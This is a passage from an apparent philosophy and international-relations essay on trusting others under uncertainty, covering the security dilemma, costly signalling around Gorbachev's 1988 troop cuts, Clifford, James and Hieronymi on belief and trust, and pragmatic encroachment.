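Intentions can change, too. A new leader may take office, or the same leader may reconsider when the balance of power shifts. Even if a government knew what its rival wanted today, it would not know what the rival will want in ten years. If the government has disbanded its army, rebuilding it may take longer than a change of leader.

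Even if all this is true and a wrong guess may be fatal, it does not follow that a state should plan as if its rivals were hostile. If nobody can be certain of a rival's good intentions, then a reasonable credence in them is below 1, but the trust threshold is usually below 1 as well. Anyone arguing from uncertainty to worst-case planning must add the premise that trusting a hostile rival is far worse than distrusting a benign one.

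### When precautions create the danger

A state that arms out of fear makes its neighbours less safe, and they may arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis gave the classic account of it in 1978. It can happen even if neither side wants anything the other has. A frightened state would buy tanks as readily as an aggressive one, so each side treats the other's new tanks as a reason to buy more. Companies racing to develop AI could fall into the same pattern. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) summarises the argument that Charles Glaser and others have made against offensive realists, that a very uncertain state may run less risk by gambling on cooperation than by taking precautions that set off a spiral of hostility with a rival that might have been benign.

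Rosato acknowledges that such spirals happen. The policy brief warns that they can lead to arms races, crises and possibly wars, and calls the situation tragic because governments can hardly avoid it. The argument can still explain why states compete, but it is harder to defend as advice to a government, because arming may lead to the same catastrophe as trusting.

Whether a state should arm against a rival whose intentions are unclear depends heavily on how likely arming is to lead to an unwanted war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that conquest and an unwanted war would each be a loss of 100. If the state doesn't arm, it loses nothing to a benign rival and 100 to a hostile one. If it arms, its expected loss to a hostile rival falls to 20, but it starts an arms race with a benign rival, which may end in war. Arming therefore reduces the state's expected loss by 80 if the rival is hostile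 and raises it by 100 times the probability of war if the rival is benign.

| Chance that arming against a benign rival leads to war | Credence in good intentions needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.50 |

Planning for the worst is nearly always right when the chance of war is 1 per cent, but when the chance is 40 per cent, a government that is three-quarters sure of its rival's good intentions should not arm. A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome would not help it choose, because it could lose 100 whether it arms or not.

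### How a concession can show good intentions

Benign states would escape the dilemma if they could identify each other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that they can do so through costly signals, which in this setting are concessions that a hostile state would be unwilling to copy. Yoder and Haynes set out the model with these payoffs:

| | Benign state | Hostile state |
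|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile states lose the same amount if a rival exploits them, but only hostile states would rather exploit a partner than cooperate with it. Each state knows its own kind and has credence t that the other is benign.

If two states meet only once, a benign state that expects other benign states to cooperate gets 2t − (1 − t) on average by cooperating and t by defecting, where t is the probability that the other state is benign. It should cooperate only if t is above 0.5. If t is 0.4, two benign states would both defect.

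Kydd adds an earlier round, over a different issue, in which every payoff is multiplied by α. Suppose t is 0.4, and a benign state will cooperate in the second round only with a partner that cooperated in the first. A hostile state can defect at once, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 2α, or 0.8α. It can also pose as benign by cooperating in the first round, for an expected loss of 0.2α, and then defect against a partner that trusts it, for an expected gain of 0.8. It will defect at once if α is above 0.8. A benign state expects 0.2α in the first round and 0.8 in the second if it cooperates, compared with 0.4α if it defects, so it will cooperate if α is below 4. When α is between 0.8 and 4, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so cooperating proves a state's good intentions.

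The first issue must matter enough that a hostile state won't give way on it just to gain trust it can exploit later, but not so much that a benign state won't dare to give way. Kydd's most optimistic result is that some suitable range exists however little the states trust each other, but the range shrinks as trust falls. When the level of trust, t, is 0.1, the importance of the first issue, α, has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Governments can hardly measure the importance of a few hundred tanks that finely, which offensive realists call a Goldilocks problem.

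A concession can be informative without being proof. Suppose a government has a credence of 0.4 that its rival is benign. A benign rival would always make a certain concession, and a hostile one would make it with probability 0.2. If the rival makes the concession, the government's credence should rise to

(0.4 × 1)/(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.4/0.52 ≈ 0.77.

This is enough for the government to hold back if its threshold is 0.67, but not if it is 0.94. On these assumptions, a rival that conceded nothing would have to be hostile. But real benign states are often too frightened to concede. If they conceded only half the time, the absence of a concession should lower the government's credence that the rival is benign only from 0.4 to about 0.29.

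Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played the game for small sums. Concessions worked in the way Kydd predicted, but less well. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Even in the most favourable conditions, where the model predicts that all benign pairs end up cooperating, only 54 per cent did. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

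Much of this suspicion was mistaken. Where cooperating first was the better choice for a benign player, players who cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who defected. In one set of conditions, cooperating first earned $0.91 on average and defecting earned $0.65. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking describes how some people behave but is not a rational response to uncertainty. Their experiment cannot show that such thinking is irrational when the possible loss is ruinous, because no participant could lose more than a dollar or two.

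### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader made a much larger concession than anyone in Washington expected. In the *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988), he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years, whatever the West did. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them.

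*Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) collects declassified documents that show the American reaction. In an estimate the previous month, intelligence analysts had judged that Moscow preferred to negotiate mutual cuts and might try to pass off a reorganisation of its forces as a reduction. As Gorbachev spoke, the CIA's head of Soviet analysis was telling senators that his analysts would have been called crazy for predicting a cut of 500,000 troops. President-elect George Bush met Gorbachev that day and said he "would need a little time to review the issues". The review took four months. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Bush ended it by challenging the Soviet Union to publish an accurate defence budget.

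Gorbachev had a peaceful reason to keep the military budget secret. He had told his colleagues in November that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figures would wreck the new foreign policy. Rosato is right that governments hide such things, but here publishing the figures would have made a conciliatory government look threatening.

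American officials had reasons for caution. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) pointed out that the cuts were vague and would leave the Soviet bloc well ahead in tanks, planes and artillery. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, feared that an early summit would produce euphoria and weaken Western resolve. The National Security Archive (2018) describes a similar worry among senior Italian officials, who complained that they would struggle to maintain defence spending once the public felt safer. That is a practical reason not to encourage trust, and it would have applied even if Gorbachev was sincere.

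By April 1989 American intelligence analysts were openly divided. Some thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space before competing again, while others thought he had fundamentally rethought Soviet interests. In the worked example, they would disagree about the 0.2 probability that a hostile Soviet Union would make the cuts. If a hostile Soviet Union in need of a rest would have made them with probability 0.8, the speech should have raised a credence of 0.4 to only about 0.45.

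Scholars still disagree along these lines about the end of the Cold War. Kydd treats it as a case of successful reassurance. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter in a 2021 book by Rosato, argues that both sides remained acutely uncertain of each other throughout, and that Moscow stopped competing because it could not afford to go on. Moscow's lack of money weakens its army cuts as evidence of good will, but they are still some evidence unless a hostile government equally short of money would have been just as likely to cut its army rather than other spending.

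The cuts also mattered regardless of Gorbachev's motives. With fewer Soviet tanks in central Europe, the West had less to lose by trusting him wrongly, so it should have required less confidence in his intentions before trusting him, even if the cuts had not made it any more confident.

Historians disagree about the effects of Bush's caution. Savranskaya and Blanton think it lost at least a year of arms reductions. They argue that a treaty halving strategic weapons, which the two countries signed only in 1991, was within reach when Bush took office, and that by the time he met Gorbachev again, in December 1989, the Soviet leader was losing the power to deliver what he had promised. Jeffrey Engel instead credits Bush with a "Hippocratic diplomacy" that tried first to do no harm, according to Etheridge (2018) in *Introduction to Roundtable on Jeffrey A. Engel, When the World Seemed New*. A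 speaker at the Gorbachev Foundation (2014) also thought that time had helped, because several years of gradual change let both sides learn new ways of dealing with each other. What the Soviet archives now reveal about Gorbachev's aims does not show that Bush was unreasonable to hesitate, since he could not read them in 1989. It does suggest that hesitating had a downside, which a worst-case planner tends to overlook.

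### How well leaders read intentions

Kydd assumes in his model that governments notice costly signals and give them the right weight. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how American leaders under Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union, and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany. These leaders often paid less attention to costly actions than to vivid impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies preferred to judge intentions by counting weapons. Leaders who already held hawkish views tended to explain concessions away as tricks or the result of economic trouble.

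Bowen (2021) points out in *Getting Your Message Across* that whether policymakers believe an adversary's signals often determines whether the two sides cooperate or compete. Some signals are safer to send than others, so a frightened government may find it easier to risk domestic reforms than cuts to its army. For example, when Gorbachev freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, he gave the West no military advantage.

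Official statements are harder to use as evidence of intentions. In letters to *International Security*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) responded to an article that found continuity in China's stated intentions. One objection was that, even if China's goals have not changed, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown.

This research supports Rosato's view that governments are bad at judging each other's intentions. It gives less support to worst-case planning, because that would encourage more suspicion in leaders who already explain away every concession.

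### When to assume the worst

People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded. Most guns they pick up are not, but the precaution takes a few seconds, a mistake can kill someone, and treating an empty gun as loaded does not make it more dangerous. Assuming the worst makes sense in cases like this, where trusting wrongly is far worse than distrusting wrongly and refusing to trust has little downside.

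Relations between rival states rarely meet the second condition, but particular precautions can. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles and to verify each other's compliance. Inspections protect a country against cheating without giving an honest partner much to fear. A new tank division on the border also protects the country, but an honest neighbour has to worry that the tanks might be used to attack.

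A government that plans for hostility, like the shopkeeper who hands over the keys, will need to use its estimate of the other side's intentions again. Two independent concessions like the one in the worked example would raise its credence in good intentions from 0.4 to about 0.94, but even a hundred would not raise it if the government had set it to zero as a precaution.

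## Whether one can believe in good intentions for practical reasons

Someone who relies on another person while doubting his intentions has good reason to want the doubt to go away. Worry is unpleasant, checking takes time, and the other person may notice the suspicion and resent it. The mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), argued that nobody should form a belief on grounds like these. In his example, a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul. But he reminds himself that it has come home from many voyages, puts his trust in Providence, and dismisses his doubts about the builders' honesty as ungenerous. He sincerely believes that the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

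Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths and would have been no less to blame if the ship had arrived safely. In Clifford's view, the shipowner had no right to his belief, because he got it by stifling his doubts instead of looking into them. Clifford's general rule was that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The rule applies to suspicion as much as to trust. In his second example, agitators on an island accuse the followers of an unpopular religion of stealing children. An inquiry finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have discovered this. The agitators are as sincere as the shipowner, but they relied on prejudice instead of investigating.

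The shopkeeper could follow this rule and still give the employee the keys. Clifford said that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak for belief, because acting and watching what happens is how they get better evidence. He would let her try the employee out, and would object only if she talked herself into believing he was honest. He would object partly because someone who has already made up her mind cannot investigate as fairly as someone in doubt.

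### When a choice cannot wait

The philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people who care about truth want both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. He said Clifford had attended only to the second aim. Someone who believes nothing will never be wrong, but will miss every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

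James did not think that people may believe whatever they like. He defended belief without proof only when a choice between two hypotheses meets four conditions:

- It is live, meaning that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities.
- It is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing.
- It is momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision is hard to reverse.
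- Evidence and reasoning cannot settle it.

James argued that when all four conditions hold, people's hopes, fears and loyalties may, and must, decide the matter, because leaving the question open is also a choice and carries the same risk of missing the truth. A man who won't propose to a woman until he is sure she will turn out to be an angel loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. On most other questions James agreed with Clifford. He thought that scientists should nearly always wait for the evidence, and that even in human affairs the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none.

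The shopkeeper's question about her employee is live, but it is hardly forced or momentous. James said that the choice between loving someone and hating him is avoidable, because one can be indifferent. Likewise, the shopkeeper can suspend judgment about whether her employee is honest. She can also decide next week, when she will probably have more evidence. A proposal of marriage fits James's conditions better, since the chance may not come again.

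James's suitor cannot put off the proposal, but he could make it while thinking it only fairly likely that he and the woman would be happy. James tended not to separate acting from believing. He measured how live a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it, and said that willingness to act irrevocably is, in practice, belief. But a shopkeeper who would lose £90 by closing should hand over the keys even if she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the man is honest, and nobody would call that believing in him. James was right that some decisions cannot wait for proof, but his argument supports belief only where believing achieves something that acting without belief would not, as in his example of a friendship that begins because one person assumes the other will like him.

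James also admitted that wanting to believe something is often not enough. A man with two dollar bills in his pocket cannot make himself feel certain that he has a hundred dollars. James thought the will could influence belief only when both hypotheses still seem possible to the person. Both do when the evidence about someone's intentions is inconclusive, so if practical reasons can ever lead a person to believe something, they should be able to do so here.

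### Why the usefulness of trust does not produce belief

Pamela Hieronymi argues in *The reasons of trust* that they cannot. Her argument has three premises:

1. To trust someone fully to do something, one must believe that he will do it.
2. One cannot believe something for reasons that one does not take to bear on whether it is true.
3. The usefulness of trusting someone does not bear on whether he will do what one trusts him to do.

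It follows that nobody can fully trust someone on the grounds that doing so would be useful, kind, valuable or morally required.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. People sometimes behave better because someone trusts them, but then the effect of the trust is evidence about what they will do.

To see the appeal of the second premise, suppose that a rich uncle offers the shopkeeper £1,000 if she can believe that her employee is honest. She could hand over the keys, praise him to customers and spend the evening recalling his good points, but the £1,000 does not help her answer whether he is honest. Hieronymi explains this by saying that a person believes something when she settles for herself whether it is true. The uncle's offer bears only on whether the belief would be worth having. If the offer convinces her that it would be, she may start looking for a way to form the belief,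 but she will not yet think that the employee is honest.

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which Hieronymi supports with several cases. Suppose you and a friend agree to meet for dinner and plan an event. Later that day you hear that all her other friends are going to her favourite restaurant to celebrate a promotion. You no longer know whether she will come, but you decide to go and wait for her. She arrives, and you tell her about your doubts. Hieronymi thinks your friend could fairly complain that you did not trust her, even though you turned up.

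In another pair of cases, you tell a friend a secret and he passes it on. In one, you were sure he would keep it. In the other, you had doubts but told him because you thought friends ought to trust each other. Hieronymi thinks the betrayal is deeper if you were sure of him, because he has broken your faith in him as well as giving away the secret. If you had doubts, you can at least console yourself that you knew you were taking a risk.

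Her most persuasive case is a friend accused of an important mistake. The friend tells you that she did not make it and asks you to trust her. You could give her the benefit of the doubt and treat her as innocent in everything you do, but she wants you to believe her. If you are still unsure, you have not done what she asked, however loyally you behave.

### Deciding to fall

Holton rejects the first premise, and his best-known example is the trust circle, an exercise from drama classes. One person stands in a ring of people who have promised to catch her. They spin her round with her eyes shut until she loses her bearings, and she falls backwards with her knees straight. Just before she falls, it feels to her as though she is deciding whether to trust them, and Holton thinks she really is. She can decide to trust them even if she is very unsure that they will catch her.

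Hieronymi replies that two things can happen at that moment. The person may ask herself whether the others will catch her and conclude that they will. If she still feels afraid, she can treat the fear as irrational, like a fear of the dark, and remind herself that people play this game all the time. Or she may not know whether they will catch her, and fall anyway so as not to hurt their feelings. Her fear is then reasonable, and she can only tell herself that the risk is worth taking. Hieronymi calls it full-fledged trust when the person believes that the others will catch her, and entrusting when she falls despite her doubts.

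Holton also applied his view to the accused friend. He accepted that you cannot decide to believe her, but he thought you could decide to trust her to tell the truth and would come to believe her as a result. Hieronymi objects that believing is unlike falling. You entrust your body to the circle simply by falling, which you can do for any reason you like. Deciding to trust your friend's word would have to cause a belief that you had not decided on. You would know that this belief came from your wish to be loyal or kind, so you would have no grounds for thinking it true, and if you were rational you would lose it.

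In *Trust and Belief*, Keren raises a similar problem for the view that you can trust a speaker without thinking her trustworthy. People who take someone's word for something always come to believe it, and they can keep the belief while knowing that they have only her word for it. This is easy to explain if they think she is honest and knows what she is talking about, because her saying it is then good evidence. It is harder to explain if their trust is an emotion, since emotions don't always come with beliefs, as when people fear something without believing it is dangerous.

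Hieronymi and Keren seem to be right about taking someone's word. But the shopkeeper's position is more like that of the person in the circle. She wants the employee to leave the money alone, and she can put it within his reach whatever she believes about him.

### Trust as acceptance

Frost-Arnold (2014), in *The cognitive attitude of rational trust*, looks for what the confident and the doubtful person in the circle have in common. On this account, one person trusts another to do something if she uses the premise that he will do it in her planning. She may believe the premise or only accept it, as a defence lawyer can accept the innocence of a client she thinks guilty.

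Because people can accept things for practical reasons, the shopkeeper can decide to trust her employee to encourage him, to save herself worry or to make up for a prejudice she suspects in herself. Frost-Arnold can therefore agree with Hieronymi about belief and disagree only about whether trust requires it. In the dinner appointment case, Frost-Arnold thinks the friend might just as naturally apologise for giving you reason to doubt her and thank you for trusting her anyway.

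One worry about this account is that trust without belief looks like pretending to trust. Frost-Arnold answers that pretence takes more planning than acceptance. If you accept that your accused friend is innocent, you plan your party on that basis and invite her. If you are only pretending, you also have to plan how to keep her from noticing. Acceptance also has limits. You cannot plan on the honesty of someone you know to be a con artist, because plans are for the actual world and their premises must bear some resemblance to it.

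In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) criticises both Hieronymi and Frost-Arnold. Against Hieronymi, Carter imagines that the person who tells the secret is certain, for no good reason, that his friend will keep it. If the depth of a betrayal depended on the strength of the belief, this irrational certainty would make the betrayal worse. Carter thinks the certainty would only make the betrayal seem worse. Carter also finds thanks as natural as complaint in these cases. For example, a teenager whose parents trust him without believing he will behave might say that they must really trust him.

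Carter argues against Frost-Arnold with the example of a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance. The parent is planning for the possibility of an accident, so she does not seem to accept that the car will come back undamaged. Yet she still trusts her child. Carter points out that insurance only limits the loss from an accident. Paying people to accompany the teenager would be different, because it would make an accident less likely.

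Frost-Arnold considers a similar case, in which a teacher trusts a guest speaker to turn up but brings a film in case she forgets. Frost-Arnold says that the teacher partly trusts the speaker and partly doesn't. This is less convincing for the parent's insurance, since careful drivers insure themselves without distrusting their own driving. A better reply is that acceptance varies with context. The parent can take it for granted that the car will be back when she plans Monday's shopping, and set that premise aside while she phones the insurer. But then Frost-Arnold needs to say in how many contexts a person must keep the premise to count as trusting, and gives no figure.

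Carter's other objection is that Frost-Arnold's account cannot distinguish good trust from bad. Suppose the parent does not want to encourage her child and only wants someone dependable to drive the car for the weekend. Choosing a teenager with a patchy record would be foolish. But Frost-Arnold's account allows her to accept that he will succeed, because she is not convinced that he will fail.

Dormandy's *Rational Faith* gives a test that would rule this out. On this view, trust can be rational even when the evidence does not support believing that the other person will come through, but only if trusting has the best expected outcome and the truster's estimates of the odds and the stakes respect her evidence. Suppose you need a lift from a railway station and an unreliable friend has offered one. If there are taxis and buses, you should take one of them. If there is no other transport and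 your aunt is dying in a hospice nearby, you should count on your friend, because there is at least some chance that he will come. It can also be rational to count on him if you are in no hurry and mainly want to help him become more reliable.

Your friend is equally unreliable in all these cases, and you ought to believe that in each one. The parent who wants a dependable driver fails Dormandy's test because she has better options.

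### Trusting for a purpose

Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, agrees with Holton that people can decide to trust without believing, but denies that they do so for some further end. In one of his examples, the essayist Michel de Montaigne gave a servant full charge of his purse and thought that such reckless trust obliged the man to be honest. Following the social theorist Jon Elster, Faulkner argues that the obligation would have vanished if Montaigne had done this simply to make the servant behave, because the servant would have understood that his master took him for a likely thief. Trust can therefore make people more honest only if the person trusting them also has some other reason to do so.

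It is not obvious why trusting is rational for someone who neither believes that things will go well nor has a purpose in trusting. Faulkner answers with the case of a man who is waiting for his wife in the middle of a messy divorce. She has always been unreliable, and he has no confidence that she will turn up. In trusting her, he accepts that she can see he is depending on her, that she will treat this as a reason to come, and that she will therefore come unless something gets in the way. If she does come, he will assume she came at least partly because he was waiting. He can give up these assumptions if the evidence against them mounts, but while he holds them he has a reason to wait.

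Faulkner admits that it may seem odd for trust to provide its own reasons in this way. The husband accepts that his wife will come because he has decided to trust her, so his acceptance cannot be what made that decision a good one. Someone waiting for a con artist could explain his behaviour the same way. Faulkner therefore justifies trust separately, by appeal to a norm that people should, other things being equal, presume well of those they have chosen to depend on. Whether there is such a norm depends on what people owe each other.

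Even without this norm, the point about Montaigne's servant means that the shopkeeper cannot reform her employee by trusting him purely as a technique, at least if he finds out. She can still hope to reform him if she also sees something in him that her trust might appeal to.

### Practical reasons for belief

Pragmatists about belief reject Hieronymi's second premise, that one cannot believe for reasons unrelated to truth. Susanna Rinard argues in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that beliefs are rational under the same conditions as anything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it has the best expected outcome, then believing something is also rational when it has the best expected outcome.

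Suppose that believing in her employee's honesty would give the shopkeeper peace of mind that she values at £15 a week. She would also stop counting the takings, which would let a thief steal an extra £40 a week. Since her credence that the employee is honest is 0.7, the belief would cost her an average of 0.3 × £40, or £12 a week, leaving her £3 better off. If she valued her peace of mind at only £5, she would be £7 worse off. On Rinard's view, the belief could be rational at £15 and irrational at £5, although the evidence is the same.

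The baker whose bread will go stale can give the man she hires the keys without believing that his intentions are good, so Rinard need not say that she should think better of him. For practical reasons to support the belief, the belief itself has to bring some benefit. The calculation also depends on the credence of 0.7, which has to come from the evidence. If the shopkeeper also set her credence by what gave her peace of mind, she could no longer work out how much the belief might harm her.

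Stephanie Leary's *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief* (2017) argues that the burden of proof is on those who deny that practical considerations can be reasons for belief, since nearly everyone agrees that they can be reasons for action. Opponents might reply that a belief is correct only if it is true, while actions have no such standard. Leary answers that they would still have to explain why that standard rules out practical reasons. They might instead say, as Hieronymi does, that people are incapable of believing for practical reasons, but Leary thinks this is false.

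In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard concedes that people may be unable to believe anything without evidence, but argues that the evidence might make a belief possible without being the person's reason for it. A driver cannot get to work without petrol, but the petrol is not her reason for going. Similarly, the shopkeeper might have seen enough balanced tills to be able to believe that the employee is honest, but believe it because she needs to stop worrying.

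Hieronymi's account suggests a reply. If the balanced tills settled the question for the shopkeeper, they are her reason for believing, and her need to stop worrying added nothing. If they did not settle it, her need cannot do so either, because it has no bearing on whether he steals. Rinard's proposal therefore works only if evidence can sometimes permit belief without compelling it, and something unrelated to truth can then determine whether one believes. Hieronymi's explanation of belief rules this out, but a pragmatist would say that the explanation assumes what she has to prove.

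Selim Berker, in *A Combinatorial Argument Against Practical Reasons for Belief* (2018), raises a different problem for anyone who thinks that both evidence and usefulness are reasons for belief. When the practical reasons for two actions are equally strong, one may do either. When the evidence for and against a proposition is equally strong, one should suspend judgment rather than pick a side. Berker argues that considerations that work so differently cannot combine into a single verdict about what to believe. Rinard can avoid this problem because, on her view, evidence counts only so far as it affects how valuable a belief would be. In *Eliminating Epistemic Rationality* (2022), she goes further and argues against the idea of a distinct, epistemic kind of rationality.

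Even if the pragmatists are right that a belief held for practical reasons can be rational, the accused friend would not be satisfied to hear that you believe her because you sleep better that way. Hieronymi thinks she would be no happier if you inferred from her record that she was probably telling the truth, as you might trust a good thermometer. She wants you to believe her because you think she is honest and would not mislead someone who was counting on her.

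### How much depends on the word "trust"

Suppose the shopkeeper hands over the keys with a credence of 0.7 that the employee is honest, plans the week around his honesty, and will feel betrayed if he steals. Holton and Frost-Arnold would say she trusts him. Hieronymi would say she has entrusted the till to him but trusts him only as far as she believes in him. They could agree about everything else, including that she has good practical reasons for what she is doing, that those reasons do not make him any more likely to be honest, and that she has not made up her mind about him.

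Hieronymi distinguishes a purist's sense of "trust", in which people trust only to the extent that they believe, from a more liberal sense, in which they trust to the extent that they risk betrayal. Someone who gives her life savings to a man she doubts trusts him a great deal in the liberal sense and very little in the purist's. Hieronymi regards the purist's sense as a natural refinement of ordinary usage, but does not deny that people also use the liberal one. She allows that, in the liberal sense, any reason for taking the risk is a reason for trusting, including a parent's wish to avoid another drive to the football pitch.

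Choosing between these senses would not settle what to do about the accused friend. You can decide to rely on her, for instance by leaving her in charge of an important project. You can also decide to accept that she is innocent when you plan your work and parties. But as Keren points out, acceptance is tied to a context, so you could do all this and still tell a colleague over lunch that you don't know whether she made the mistake. If she heard about that remark, she would have reason to be hurt, whichever sense of "trust" we chose.

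## Whether stakes change how much evidence belief requires

Hieronymi denied that anyone can believe in a person's honesty because the belief would be useful. But practical considerations might affect belief indirectly, by changing how much evidence a person needs to be justified in believing. Philosophers call this idea pragmatic encroachment. Its opponents hold that two people with the same evidence are either both justified in a belief or both unjustified, whatever each has to lose.

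### Two trains to Foxboro

The standard examples come from Fantl and McGrath's *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). In the first, you are at a station in Boston, waiting for a train to Providence to visit friends. To make conversation, you ask the man beside you whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro. He says it does, and that he was told so when he bought his ticket. You would slightly prefer an express, but it hardly matters to you. Fantl and McGrath think his answer is good enough evidence for you to know that the train stops at Foxboro.

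In the second example, your career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible. You have a ticket for a train that leaves in two hours and would get you there just in time. You overhear the same conversation about a train that leaves in 15 minutes. The man might have misheard, or the ticket seller might have misunderstood him. You have the same evidence as before, but Fantl and McGrath think that you should check, and that until you do, you don't know that the earlier train stops at Foxboro.

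An opponent could reply that you do know in the second case but should check anyway. Fantl and McGrath therefore added an argument linking knowledge to action. Suppose you know that the train stops at Foxboro, and that if it does, the best thing to do is to board without asking anyone. Then you seem to know that boarding without asking is best, so it must be rational to do it. But it isn't rational when your career is at stake, so in that case you don't know that the train stops at Foxboro. They extended the argument to belief and concluded that you are justified in believing something only if it is rational for you to choose between your options as if it were true.

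Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, describes a counterexample from critics. A surgeon who has studied a patient's chart knows that the left kidney has to come out, but it is still reasonable for her to check the chart again just before she operates. If that is right, people can know something even when it isn't rational for them to act on it without checking. To keep their principle, Fantl and McGrath would have to say that the surgeon no longer knows which kidney to remove when she is about to operate.

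### The same evidence about a babysitter

Suppose a neighbour recommends a babysitter to a couple, which gives them a credence of 0.95 that she means to keep her promises. They could phone another family she has worked for, who would know for certain, but the time and embarrassment would count as a loss of 1.

In July they only want her to water the tomatoes while they are on holiday. If she does not mean to do it, they lose plants worth 10. Without the call, their expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, so the call is not worth making. They would not make it if they were certain of her either, so they can reasonably act as if she means to keep her word. In September they want her to stay overnight with their two-year-old. If she does not mean to stay in the house, the loss might be 10,000. Their expected loss without the call is now 500, so they should make it, although they would not if they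 were certain of her. On Fantl and McGrath's view, they might be justified in July in believing that she means to keep her promises, but they cannot be in September, even though their credence is 0.95 both times.

As with the shopkeeper's call to a previous employer, it is rational to skip a conclusive check that costs m, when misplaced reliance would cost L, only if

p > 1 − m/L.

This gives a threshold of 0.9 for the tomatoes and 0.9999 for the child. The threshold also rises when checking is easier. If the couple could send a text message, with a disutility of 0.1, instead of calling, the threshold for the tomatoes would be 0.99, and their credence would be too low even in July. Fantl and McGrath accept that if a mistake would be infinitely bad, only certainty is enough. Someone who considered a catastrophe infinitely bad could almost never be justified in believing that a person able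 to cause one meant well.

On this model, the danger to the child only raises the threshold that the evidence must meet. It is not evidence about the babysitter, and it does not make the neighbour's recommendation less reliable. Schmidt (2023), in *Reasons, attenuators, and virtue*, compares this to American law, which requires a probability of about 0.9 to 0.95 for a criminal conviction but only about 0.5 in a civil case. Schmidt sets out two other ways in which stakes could matter. The danger could be a reason against believing, to be weighed against the recommendation. Or it could weaken the recommendation as a reason to believe, much as the fact that a friend's trouble is his own fault weakens your reason to help him without being a reason not to help.

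Schmidt prefers this last account, partly because defenders of the threshold model have not explained how much evidence belief requires when nothing is at stake. When L is smaller than m, the formula puts the threshold below zero. But nobody thinks that a belief with trivial consequences needs no evidence at all, so some other standard has to set the minimum.

The threshold model also differs from Rinard's view, on which the benefits of having a belief can make it rational. Fantl and McGrath imagine that somebody threatens you with great pain unless you stop believing that George W. Bush, then in office, is president. They think you should try to get rid of the belief, but that you are still justified in holding it. They think the same of a parent who could not bear to believe that her son had committed a crime, when the evidence is that he did. Her misery would come from having the belief,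 whether or not it was true. The couple, by contrast, worry about what might happen if they acted on a false belief.

### What people say about knowledge

Fantl and McGrath thought it intuitive that the first traveller knows where the train stops and the second does not. Researchers have since tested whether most people judge such cases the same way. In the largest such test, *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2017), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave a short story, translated into 14 languages, to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries.

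In the story, Bob and his wife plan to pay some money into the bank on a Friday, but the queues are long. Bob suggests coming back on Saturday. When his wife says that the bank might be closed, he replies that he knows it will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Half the participants, roughly, read that the deposit was not urgent. The others read that an important cheque would bounce unless the money was in the account by Monday. Rose and colleagues analysed the answers of the 3,530 people who correctly remembered how important the deposit was:

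| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's statement that he knows is true | 85% | 82% |
| Bob knows, and does not merely think he knows | 63% | 58% |

The researchers asked the second question in case people answering the first were simply taking Bob's point of view. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny, far short of the switch between knowledge and ignorance that philosophers had expected.

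Other experiments have found larger effects by asking a different question. Ángel Pinillos asked how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before he knew that it had no typing errors. The median answer was two when errors hardly mattered and five when they mattered a lot. Rose and colleagues point out that the pattern persisted when other researchers replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". People may therefore have been judging how careful the student ought to be.

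In a later study, *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, Porter and colleagues put both kinds of question to people from 17 populations in 11 countries. They found no effect of stakes when the question fixed the evidence and asked whether someone knew, but they did find one, across cultures, when it asked how much evidence someone would have to collect in order to know. These results suggest that people expect more checking before a risky decision, but that higher stakes don't make them less willing to say that someone who has stopped checking knows. That fits the opponent's view that the second traveller knows but should ask anyway.

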